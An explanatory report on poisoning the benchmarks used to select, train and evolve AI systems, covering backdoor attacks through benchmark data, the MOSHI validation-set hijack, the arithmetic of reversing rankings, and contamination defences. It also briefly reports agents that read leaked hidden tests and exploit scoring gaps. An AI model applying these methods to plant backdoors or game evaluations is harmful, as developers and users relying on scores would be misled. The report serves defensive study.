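# Poisoning of the benchmarks used to select and train AI systems

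## How benchmarks shape AI systems, and what poisoning one means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers look at benchmark scores when deciding which version of a model to release, and customers look at them when deciding which model to buy. In some research projects, a program edits itself and keeps the edits that raise its score. A benchmark's author therefore has some influence over systems they never work on. A poisoned benchmark is one that somebody has written or altered to exploit that influence and change the systems that others select by it, train on it or evolve against it.

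Relying on benchmarks is common. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It also says that good evaluation practice is expected to inform decisions about buying and installing AI. Organisations short of time and expertise are unlikely to read through a benchmark's tasks.

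### A team choosing between two models

Suppose a small company wants a model that repairs bugs in Python programs. It fine-tunes an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific collection of examples, here a few thousand bugs with their repairs. Every few hours the training software saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The last checkpoint is not always the best, so the team tests each one on several hundred other bugs. Data that developers keep out of training and use to choose between candidates, like these bugs, is called a validation set. Choosing one candidate by its score is called model selection.

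The team does this for two training recipes and produces two candidates, version A and version B. It uses a public benchmark to compare them with each other and with the rest of the market. Many benchmarks have a training split that anyone may train on and a test set that developers should use only for measurement. This benchmark's test set has 500 programming tasks.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it open files, run programs and try again after a failure, the team adds a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and code that turn the model into an agent. (Some people call this a "harness", but others use that word for the code that runs the evaluation.) Scaffolding design complicates measurement, and NAAIMES (2026), a guide to automated evaluation from an international network of government AI institutes, gives it as one reason for leaving agent testing to other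 documents.

Say version A solves 312 of the 500 tasks and version B solves 305. The team releases A and submits it to a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. Because their scores differ by only seven tasks, an attacker may need to change very little of the benchmark to reverse the team's choice.

In textbook practice, developers use the validation set to choose a model and the test set only to measure the one they chose. Here the team also used the test set to choose, which is common. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make reported results misleading, including repeatedly checking the test score and adjusting settings in response. The paper discusses this as a source of inflated scores, but it also means that an attacker who poisons the test set can change the product itself, not just how its performance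 is reported.

Benchmark scores also depend on the code used to run the test. Leech and colleagues mention that the model Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, under one group's evaluation code than under two others', which they attribute to very subtle differences in how the code formatted the prompts. So the benchmark that an attacker might alter includes this code as well as the questions and answers.

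### Four routes from a benchmark to a finished system

The simplest way a benchmark shapes AI systems is by ranking candidates, as the team did with A and B. An attacker who alters the tasks or the answers can make the weaker candidate rank above the stronger one. This doesn't change the candidates themselves, so the attack can only affect which existing candidate the developer picks.

Benchmarks also shape AI systems through training. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe how developers bring benchmark data into their models in pursuit of higher scores. Developers fine-tune on the official training split, or adopt datasets that third parties offer as a way to raise the score. Some train on the test set itself, by accident or on purpose. A developer can also ask a language model to write new examples from the test items and train on those.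 Wu and colleagues also consider an attacker who leaves the benchmark untouched and instead poisons a third-party dataset that developers adopt to raise their score.

A third route is through self-modifying agents, which edit their own scaffold between generations and keep versions according to their benchmark scores. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied three such systems from recent research. In each, the agent attempts the benchmark tasks, a language model reads the record and proposes an improvement, the system implements the proposal, and the cycle starts again. The cycle adds instructions and tools around the underlying language model but never changes the model itself, so an audit of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) would miss anything harmful in those additions. Unlike ranking A and B, this process creates new candidates,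 which gives the benchmark's author more ways to influence the result.

The last route reaches people who never run the benchmark. Buntz (2026) notes in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that companies cite leaderboard positions in press releases, investors use them to justify valuations, and engineers use them to choose which model to deploy. A manipulated ranking could steer many of those engineers to the same bad model. This reliance on leaderboards is good evidence that the route is open, but not that anyone has used it to spread a harmful model.

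More than one of these routes can shape the same system. Our bug-fixing company, for example, may well have picked its starting model from a leaderboard before running any comparisons of its own.

### Poisoning, backdoors and attack success rate

For benchmarks, data poisoning means deliberately altering data so that a system built or chosen with it behaves as the attacker wants. The usual definition is narrower. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) reserves the term for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The taxonomy covers six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, the model and the source code, but not control of the data a developer uses to choose between finished systems. If an attacker corrupts only that data, the training data stays clean, and a defender who inspects only the training data will miss the attack.

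A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only on inputs with a particular feature, the trigger. NIST traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then misclassified any image that carried the patch. In text, the trigger can be a rare word or something much harder to spot, such as the topic of a question, which Wu and colleagues used in several of their tests.

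Researchers measure how well an attack worked by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the system shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. If a model misbehaves on 90 of 100 new inputs that contain the trigger, the rate is 90%. Wu and colleagues also measure the rate before training and report the difference, because the model might have given the attacker's answer anyway. If the original model already did so on 15 of the 100 inputs, training added 75 percentage points.

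Studies measure such percentages over different sets of cases. Wu and colleagues measure the rate over inputs that contain the trigger. Roesner and Kohno measure it over neutral held-out tasks, which are outside the benchmark and neither need nor suggest the unwanted behaviour. Their attack is meant to produce insecure code in ordinary work without a secret trigger, so a high rate there indicates a more general fault than the same rate for a backdoor.

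### Honest errors, contamination and poisoning

Benchmarks contain many unintentional errors. Leech and colleagues cite error rates above 9% for MMLU as a whole and 57% for its virology questions. Buntz reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Wu and colleagues report that Epoch AI, which maintains the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, updated its questions after its own review found errors. Some errors reveal the answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking exercise in a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. Roesner and Kohno found a similar leak in two of the systems they studied. The files given to the agent still held the hidden tests and the reference solution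 in their version history, and one model looked there.

Contamination, by contrast, is the presence of benchmark test data, or text derived from it, in training data. It inflates scores because the model has already seen the test material. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tries to limit contamination by keeping its datasets inaccessible to model developers. Much contamination is plausibly accidental, since nobody can read a training corpus of several terabytes, but Leech and colleagues class it as deliberate when a developer rephrases test questions and trains on the result.

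In deliberate contamination, a developer trains on the test set and deceives the people who trust the score, whereas in poisoning the developer is the victim of whoever wrote the benchmark or tampered with it. Poisoning through training still depends on contamination, because a poisoned test set does this kind of damage only if a developer trains on it or on text made from it. Tools that detect contamination look for overlapping text but don't check whether that text is hostile.

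Some of the terms in the literature are confusing. Roesner and Kohno call an agent "contaminated" when their attack has changed it, but "poisoned" is clearer. "Decontamination" can mean removing training examples that resemble test items, which is better called overlap filtering, or removing planted behaviour from a system that already has it, which is better called recovery. CAISI uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model accesses information that reveals the answer to a task, and "grader gaming" for cases where a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In both cases, the system under test is cheating, and the benchmark's author may be entirely honest.

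Intent distinguishes poisoning from honest error, but a wrong answer in a benchmark file looks the same whether a tired annotator or an attacker put it there. A defender can fix the item either way, but it makes sense to distrust everything else from the same source only if an attacker was responsible.

### Four questions about the attacker

Security researchers use a threat model to describe an attacker. It is a list of assumptions, mainly about what the attacker wants, controls, knows and cannot touch. NIST similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its knowledge categories range from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing. Researchers specify what the attacker cannot touch so that their experiments don't assume more access than a real attacker would have.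 Roesner and Kohno, for example, had to rewrite an internal prompt in one of their three systems before the attack would work there, and they say a real attacker in their threat model could not have done so.

| Route | Wants | Controls | Needs to know | Cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidates | The developer to keep a worse candidate, or one with a particular flaw | Some of the tasks, answers or scoring | Roughly how the candidates differ, and how the developer scores them | The candidates and their training data |
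| Benchmark data in training | A backdoor, plus a higher score that makes the data attractive | The training split, the test set or both | That developers train on this data or on text made from it | The starting model, the training code, other suppliers' data |
| Agent that rewrites itself | Later versions that write insecure code on ordinary tasks | The whole benchmark, including its scoring | How the agent turns failures into edits, and which insecure habits its model will adopt | The starting agent, its scaffold and the model inside it |
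| Public ranking | Many people to download a particular model | The leaderboard's tasks or its scores | How the leaderboard ranks models, and who follows it | Rival models and the downloaders' own systems |

The middle two rows largely follow the threat models of Wu and colleagues and of Roesner and Kohno. The other two are inferences from how selection and leaderboards work. In all four rows, the knowledge requirement is the least strict, because an attacker can make up for missing knowledge by experimenting privately on similar models.

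The developer's access also matters. Wu and colleagues distinguish developers who can read the test items from those who only receive a score. Hiding the items stops a developer from training on them, but it doesn't protect against a poisoned training split. It also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks, and they may not know who made or funded the benchmark. Wu and colleagues cite FrontierMath, whose creator did not disclose OpenAI's funding until after OpenAI had announced its results on the benchmark.

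### Experiments and real cases

The direct evidence that poisoned benchmarks work comes from research experiments, and for language models it is very new. In work from September 2026, Roesner and Kohno got self-modifying agents to write insecure code on neutral tasks. Soon afterwards, Wu and colleagues planted backdoors through data that also raised benchmark scores. Roesner and Kohno present their attacks as proofs of concept, and Wu and colleagues say they did not test whether a higher score would persuade real developers to adopt the data.

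A brief search of news and research papers in October 2026 found no confirmed case of benchmark poisoning outside an experiment, but it did not cover AI incident databases and may have missed some. It did find other kinds of poisoning. NIST lists three incidents: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter, and doctored ransomware samples were submitted to the VirusTotal scanning service. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* relays reports that Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda, and that popular chatbots have cited its pages. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to spoil future training data in protest. According to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data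 poisoning in machine learning*, a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic opened a backdoor in a large language model with only 250 tampered documents.

These cases show that people try to poison AI systems through whatever data the systems take in. NIST adds that such attacks are hard to carry out because they require some control over training, and that the attackers in its three incidents relied on systems that kept updating themselves from new input. Poisoning a benchmark may require less control, because developers fetch the benchmark themselves. The lack of a confirmed case of benchmark poisoning is only mildly reassuring, because a poisoned item could easily pass for one of the honest mistakes that benchmarks already contain.

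## Steering model selection by corrupting the validation data

In early research on data poisoning, the attacker could add bad examples to the training data but not to the data the developer used to check the model. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes of examples. Their attacker adds one training example with the wrong label, measures the retrained classifier's error, changes the example slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

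The validation set in this attack belongs to the attacker, who uses its 500 images to measure the damage. The victim never chooses between models. Biggio and colleagues fixed the classifier's regularisation parameter, which controls how closely it fits individual examples, at 1. This parameter is a hyperparameter, a setting that a developer picks before training starts. Developers use validation data largely to choose hyperparameters, so the experiment left out the step that a poisoned benchmark would exploit.

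*Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) describes an attack on feature selection, the step in which a program decides which properties of the input a classifier will use. The attacker adds training points so that the program selects features that are easy to fake later. For example, a spammer can easily fool a filter that relies on a handful of words by leaving those words out. Like corrupting the validation data, this attack influences a selection step, but it does so through the training data.

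### Poisoned training data and trusted validation data

A developer who chooses the hyperparameters again after an attack may undo part of the damage. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argued that earlier studies had missed this by holding hyperparameters constant, and had therefore made classifiers look more fragile than they were. They modelled the attack as a contest over the error on the validation set:

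min over Λ, max over P, of L(V, w)

Here Λ stands for the developer's hyperparameters, P for the attacker's training points, V for the validation set, and w for the weights that result from training on the poisoned data with those hyperparameters. The attacker tries to maximize the loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and the developer tries to minimize it.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, extended the tests to small neural networks and let the attacker replace up to 35% of the training points. In their tests on a simple linear classifier, the regularisation selected by the developer's procedure grew stronger as the amount of poison increased, then levelled off. Stronger regularisation reduces the influence of any one example, so the test error rose only moderately. It rose much more when the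 developer kept the setting that suited clean data.

By 2021 researchers knew that an attacker could change which settings a developer selects, although in these experiments the change helped the developer because the validation data was clean. Both papers assume a small set of trusted points that the attacker can read but not alter. The 2023 paper points out that cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly splits one dataset into different training and validation parts, would lose this protection because poisoned points would end up in both parts. A larger trusted set wasn't always better, since the attacker could also use it to design poison that worked more reliably on new data.

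### How MOSHI corrupts only the validation set

Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues (2026), in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, drop the assumption that validation data can be trusted. Their attack, MOSHI (model selection hijacking), changes only the validation set, and they believe it is the first to do so. *Moshi Moshi?* (Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer account, gives many of the details.

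The developer in their set-up trains a grid of candidates, one for each combination of hyperparameters, and keeps the candidate with the lowest validation loss:

chosen model = argmin over c in C of L(c, V)

Model selection computes argmin_{c ∈ C} L(c, V), which is the candidate c in the set C with the lowest loss L on the validation set V. The attacker replaces some or all of V with poisoned examples but leaves the training data, the candidates and the selection code unchanged. The code still correctly returns the candidate with the lowest loss on the data it receives.

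The attacker also picks a hijack metric, a measure of whatever they want to increase. Pajola and colleagues tried four. One is the loss on the original validation set, which an attacker raises to get a model that performs badly on new data. Another is latency, the time a model takes to process a given set of inputs. The last two are energy use, which the researchers estimate with a hardware simulator, and the number of active neurons, which they use instead where the simulator doesn't work.

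To make the poisoned examples, they use a variational autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses examples into short codes and learns to generate new examples from random codes. Developers normally train one to produce output that resembles the originals. MOSHI adds a term called the hijack cost:

H = average over c in C of w(c) × L(c, G), where w(c) = (M − m(c)) / (M − S)

G is the set of generated examples, m(c) is candidate c's score on the hijack metric, and M and S are the largest and smallest scores in the grid. Suppose an attacker wants a slow model and the grid contains three models, which take 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds. Their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. Raising H therefore favours examples on which the fastest model does badly, with the 20-millisecond model's performance counting half as much.

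Because the slow model has a weight of 0, H doesn't reward examples on which it does well. Examples that confuse all three models equally would also give a high H, and then the slow model might not be selected. This could be one reason the attack sometimes fails.

The generator's full training objective is (R + K − H)², where R is the reconstruction error (how much the output differs from the originals), K keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, and H is the hijack cost. The objective is smallest when H equals R + K, so training tends to pull the hijack cost and the reconstruction error together. The two follow the same trend in a plot by Petrucci and colleagues. The resulting examples bear little or no resemblance to the original digits, photographs and recordings. Anyone who looked through the file would probably notice, although Petrucci and colleagues think later attacks might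 produce better fakes.

### What the attacker has to know

Pajola and colleagues test two kinds of attacker. The white-box attacker has the trained candidate models, including their weights. The black-box attacker knows only which network designs and settings the developer will try. This attacker trains surrogate models with the same designs and settings and attacks those, hoping that examples that mislead the surrogates will also mislead the real candidates. The two attackers did about equally well.

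However, in the 2025 account, even the black-box attacker can read the training data and can read and rewrite the validation data. The 2026 abstract describes an attack "without any access to training data, model internals, or system configuration", which is accurate only if "access" means the ability to change these things. Someone who publishes a dataset with ready-made splits would know the training data but would have to guess the developer's grid.

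Pajola and colleagues consider attacks on published datasets, such as those on Kaggle and Hugging Face, whose training and validation splits hundreds of projects reuse. They also consider companies that train models for clients. A dishonest provider could tamper with the validation data so that the client chooses a model that costs more to run, and then bill for the extra computing.

Developers often rely on one public split to select models. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, note that the official example code for the PyTorch library tests a model on ImageNet's public validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The developers of RoBERTa, a language model, also selected checkpoints on a public split and reported their results on the same data.

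Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the harm of choosing a model and reporting its score on the same data. The reported scores rose, but usually by less than they varied from one run to the next, and the rankings of the models barely changed. This finding applies to untampered data, where the quirks of a split would not be expected to favour one candidate consistently, but an attacker can choose quirks that do. Because the practice otherwise does little harm, developers will probably continue it, which helps an attacker who can tamper with the split.

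### What happened on three datasets

Pajola and colleagues attacked models for MNIST, CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and Speech Commands (one-second recordings of spoken words). The table gives their results when they replaced the whole validation set. Each ratio is the metric's value for the model selected under attack divided by its value for the model that clean data would have selected, so a ratio above 1 means the attack caused harm.

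| Hijack metric | Attacker | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (loss on clean data) | White-box | 21.27 | 1.12 | 4.14 |
| | Black-box | 21.27 | 1.18 | 2.32 |
| Latency | White-box | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | Black-box | 3.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Energy (simulated) | White-box | 1.24 | 1.01 | not measured |
| | Black-box | 1.24 | 1.01 | not measured |
| Active neurons | White-box | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
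| | Black-box | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

Pajola and colleagues say in their abstract that the attack led to worse generalisation, higher latency and higher energy consumption on both vision and speech benchmarks. Their results only partly support this. Generalisation got worse on all three datasets, although on CIFAR10 the loss rose by only 12% to 18%. Latency rose clearly only on MNIST. On Speech Commands, the attacker tried to make the developer pick a slow model, but the model the developer picked took 20% less time than the one clean data would have selected. Simulated energy use rose by 24% on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR10. The simulator couldn't handle the speech models, and the measure used in its place fell.

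The averages in the 2025 account make the attack look more consistent than it is. Petrucci and colleagues report an 83.33% increase in latency, which matches the mean of the six latency ratios. Without the two MNIST ratios, the mean is 0.84, a 16% decrease. They also report an average attack success rate of 75.42%. This is a share of the model grids they attacked, not of test inputs, and they count any increase in the hijack metric as a success. The black-box latency attack on the full CIFAR10 grid therefore has a 100% success rate with a slowdown of only 0.1%.

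Even the MNIST results may be poor evidence that an attacker can choose which trait to promote. Petrucci and colleagues mention that the MNIST attacks led to the same model whichever hijack metric they used, so the four MNIST ratios seem to describe one network that is inaccurate, slow and power-hungry. The ratios are also hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper's statement that the attack has a negligible effect on classification except under the generalisation metric.

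One possible explanation is that the MNIST grid contained some very bad models. It had 180 networks, with one to ten layers and a wide range of learning rates, so a few may have learned almost nothing. When the validation set is full of meaningless images, a model that spreads its probability evenly across the classes can have a lower loss than a good model that is confidently wrong. If the grid included such models, random noise might have worked nearly as well as the generator. Neither paper reports a comparison with random noise.

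Petrucci and colleagues also tried replacing only part of the validation set, starting at 10%. On the two image datasets, they saw no clear advantage in replacing all of it, which suggests that replacing much less could be enough for an attacker. The results on Speech Commands were erratic, and some of the attacks backfired badly.

The experiments used only small classifiers, with 42 candidates in the CIFAR10 grid and 16 in the speech grid, and one graphics card was enough for all of them. The developer also used one fixed validation set, and Pajola and colleagues leave cross-validation to future work. Since the developer keeps a clean test set, they should notice in a final check if a model's loss is 21 times too high, but a model that is only slow would pass unless somebody timed it.

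MOSHI shows that corrupting the validation data alone can change which model a developer picks. There is much less evidence that an attacker can reliably use this to get a model with a particular trait selected.

### How many tasks it takes to reverse a ranking

Two gaps between the candidates determine how many tasks an attacker has to poison. (The example that follows is this report's own arithmetic, with made-up numbers.) Suppose model A leads model B by d = 2 percentage points on clean tasks, while B leads A by g = 50 points on poisoned ones. If a share p of the tasks is poisoned, A's overall lead is:

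(1 − p) × d − p × g

A's average lead over B reaches zero when the poisoned share p is d/(d + g), which is 2/52, or 3.85%, and B wins above that share. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, the attacker needs to poison 20. A then solves 9.6 more of the 480 clean tasks than B on average, while B solves 10 more of the 20 poisoned tasks than A.

The margin in the earlier bug-fixing example was even smaller, 312 tasks against 305. With that 1.4-point lead and the same g, an attacker would need only 14 poisoned tasks.

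Suppose the developer averages the scores from k equally weighted benchmarks, A has the same clean lead on all of them, and the attacker has poisoned only one. The attacker must now also overcome A's lead on the clean benchmarks, so the share of hostile tasks needed in the poisoned one is k times as large, or kd/(d + g). That share is 38.5% for ten benchmarks, or 193 tasks out of 500, and 96.2% for 25. With 26 or more benchmarks, B can't overtake A even if every task in the poisoned one is hostile.

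These figures depend heavily on g:

| B's lead on poisoned tasks (g) | Share needed, one benchmark | Tasks out of 500 | Share needed, one of ten | Out of reach from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16.7% | 84 | Out of reach | 6 benchmarks |
| 50 points | 3.85% | 20 | 38.5% | 26 benchmarks |
| 100 points | 1.96% | 10 | 19.6% | 51 benchmarks |

Getting a large g is probably the hard part for the attacker. It requires tasks, or an answer key, on which the two candidates behave very differently, and two checkpoints from one training run may agree on almost everything. Models from different companies are likely to differ more.

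Averaging over more benchmarks helps only if the attacker can't poison the others. If all the benchmarks are the same size, the attacker needs to poison 3.85% of all the tasks however many benchmarks there are, and averaging only makes it harder to fit the poisoned tasks into a single benchmark.

The formula also treats the scores as exact. On 500 tasks, a model that solves about 62% has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points from the choice of tasks alone. A 2-point lead is therefore doubtful even on clean data, and an attacker who corrupts fewer than 20 tasks could still make the wrong choice considerably more likely.

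A developer could rank models by how many benchmarks each one wins instead of by average score. A huge win on one benchmark would then count no more than a narrow one, so A would still win nine to one in the ten-benchmark example. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares several such rules for a related kind of cheating, in which a developer trains a model on a benchmark's own datasets to get it to the top. On BBH, a suite of 24 tasks with scores for 4,507 models, the developer would have to train on a median of 13 tasks if the leaderboard used the average, and 22 if it used mean win rate, which scores a model by how often it beats the others. A simple majority of head-to-head wins was no safer than the average, with a median of 12. This is consistent with the ten-benchmark example because the attacker there controls only one benchmark, while the cheating developer can train on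 as many tasks as necessary.

### Choosing a trait and creating one

Under any of these rules, the developer can only pick from the existing candidates. If the slowest model in a grid is 5% slower than the best one, an attacker who wants a slow model can cause a slowdown of at most 5%. Petrucci and colleagues found that the attack had more impact when the candidates were more varied. This may partly explain why MNIST, with by far the largest grid, shows such high ratios while CIFAR10 shows almost none.

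Many undesirable traits arise without anybody planting them. Some candidates are slower than others, cost more to run, or write less secure code. If each candidate independently has a 1 in 20 chance of having a particular flaw, a group of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one flawed candidate, and a group of a hundred almost certainly includes one. A developer who tries more candidates therefore gives the attacker more to choose from. Candidates from the same training recipe have a lot in common, so the real chances are probably lower.

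With a backdoor, however, the attacker has to create the behaviour before a poisoned ranking can promote it, because practically no honestly trained model will happen to misbehave on a secret trigger. The attacker can publish a model that already has the backdoor and use the poisoned benchmark to rank it at the top, or get poisoned data into the developer's training. An attacker who controls only the test set, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate case, has to rely on contamination to get that data into training. Choosing a trait and creating one are harder to separate in self-modifying agents, since they produce new candidates after every round of selection.

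Even an attacker who can only choose among existing traits may be able to prepare a second attack. Pajola and colleagues suggest that the attacker could steer developers towards architectures that leak more information. Such a model could have an excellent score and answer with complete honesty, and still be the one the attacker most wanted the developer to deploy.

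## Test-data contamination and the defences that assume honest authors

An attacker who controls only a test set needs developers to train on it. Developers often do, many without knowing it. Researchers have worked on this contamination for years and have several ways to prevent or detect it. They didn't develop these methods with poisoned benchmarks in mind, but some happen to hinder attackers.

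### How test items reach training data

Much contamination comes from web crawlers, which copy benchmark questions that their authors have posted online. One of the resulting collections, a widely used set of source code called The Stack v2, takes up more than 90 terabytes, according to *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026). *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's finding that 25% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, had entered GPT-4's training data.

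Some authors build benchmarks from material already online. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. Many developers train models on those projects. Even if they remove every copy of the benchmark from their training data, their models may still learn the fixes from the projects.

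Other developers may deliberately train on test items to raise their scores. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta did so with its Llama 4 models, which Meta denied. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model for a single pass on questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam, its score on those questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%.

Test items can also enter training data through another model's output or through users' prompts. Leech and colleagues describe "contamination laundering", in which a model that has seen the test data writes training examples for another model. They also mention companies that train on what their users type, which may include benchmark questions entered to test the product. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI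 model. A match doesn't always mean that test data leaked. One of the 21 problems was to add up the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise so common that the model could have written it without having seen HumanEval.

### Overlap filtering

A developer who has both the training data and the test set can compare them and delete the matches. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. This method is fast and catches exact copies, but changing a few words is enough to defeat it. It also produces false matches, such as two different algebra questions with the same four answer options.

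A more flexible method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags pairs whose embeddings are close together. The developer has to choose a similarity threshold, and the right one varies by subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

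They proposed adding a language model as a judge. For each test item, their program finds the training examples with the closest embeddings and prompts GPT-4 to judge whether any of them is really the same question. The table gives their results for MMLU's US history questions, on 100 matching pairs and 100 random ones. The F1 score combines the share of true matches a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect method scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a method that finds no matches scores 0.

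| Method | Unchanged questions | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of ten words | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA model) | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings (multilingual model) | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 as judge | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

A language model also wrote the reworded questions, so the judge might do less well on rewordings by people.

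Training on reworded test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on the originals. Llama 2 13B went from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU after training on a version with reworded questions and options, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the MMLU models trained on the reworded test 16 times, so a single paraphrase in a huge corpus would have a much smaller effect.

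It isn't always clear what a filter should remove. In GSM-8K, Yang and colleagues found a training problem that differed from a test problem only in its names and numbers. They left open whether this counts as contamination.

A good overlap filter is a real obstacle to an attacker who has poisoned a test set and is waiting for developers to train on it. It protects much less against poison in a training split or a third-party dataset, because that poison doesn't have to resemble any test item. Wu and colleagues found that backdoors could remain after overlap filtering.

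### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that an author puts in every file of a benchmark. Developers search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. One search covers every benchmark that uses the same string, and Leech and colleagues recommend reusing the one from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Outsiders can also easily use the string to check a model for contamination, because a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it.

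Canary strings only work if everyone cooperates. A website that copies the questions may leave out the string, a paraphrase won't contain it, and a developer who wants a higher score can ignore it. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canaries and that authors put their files behind a password, which would at least keep out ordinary crawlers. An attacker who wants developers to train on a test set would leave the canary out.

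### Inferring what a model has seen

Outsiders can't filter training data that a company keeps secret, so they have to look for evidence of contamination in the finished model. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to do better on text they have trained on. A variant called Min-K% Prob uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, because almost any model can predict boilerplate, even in text it hasn't trained on.

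These methods have performed poorly on large language models. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) cites a large study by Duan and colleagues in which the methods barely beat random guessing. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes this to developers training models on enormous datasets and usually showing them each text only once.

In 2026, Katzy and colleagues ran the Poisoned Chalice competition to see whether anyone could do better on source code. Competitors had to distinguish files that a model had trained on from files it hadn't. Despite its name, the competition had nothing to do with poisoning. Competitors could inspect the weights of two StarCoder2 models while developing their methods, which the organisers then also tested on Mellum, a model held back for the final evaluation.

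The organisers scored entries by AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random training file above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The winner, SERSEM, scored 0.773 on the smaller StarCoder2 model and 0.753 on Mellum. The other entry and the three standard methods scored between 0.563 and 0.613. SERSEM gives little weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and other traces of the programmer, and it also uses the model's internal activations.

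Even SERSEM's result may be inflated. To stop competitors from relying on vocabulary, the organisers trained a simple word-counting classifier to separate seen from unseen files and kept only the files it misclassified. This could reverse the vocabulary difference instead of removing it, and a method that learns from labelled examples might exploit the reversed difference. Mellum's test files went through the same selection, so SERSEM's good result on them doesn't rule this out.

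An AUC of about 0.77 isn't enough to accuse a developer over one file. A user who wants to be nearly certain of every flag has to set the threshold so high that the method misses most of the files the model trained on. A benchmark author could pool the evidence from hundreds of tasks, but would need similar tasks that the model has definitely not seen. SERSEM also needs the model's weights, which many companies don't release. Researchers were still working on the basic questions later in 2026, in papers such as *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* and *OLMo-Detect*.

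Investigators can also try to get a model to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified for 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so from the task's ID alone. Recitation is much stronger evidence of contamination than a slightly raised probability. Failure to recite proves little, however, because a model trained on reworded items may be able to give the answers without reproducing the original text.

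### Hidden, split and renewed test sets

Authors can avoid much of this detective work by not publishing the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private and making its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does) public. They base this partly on the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

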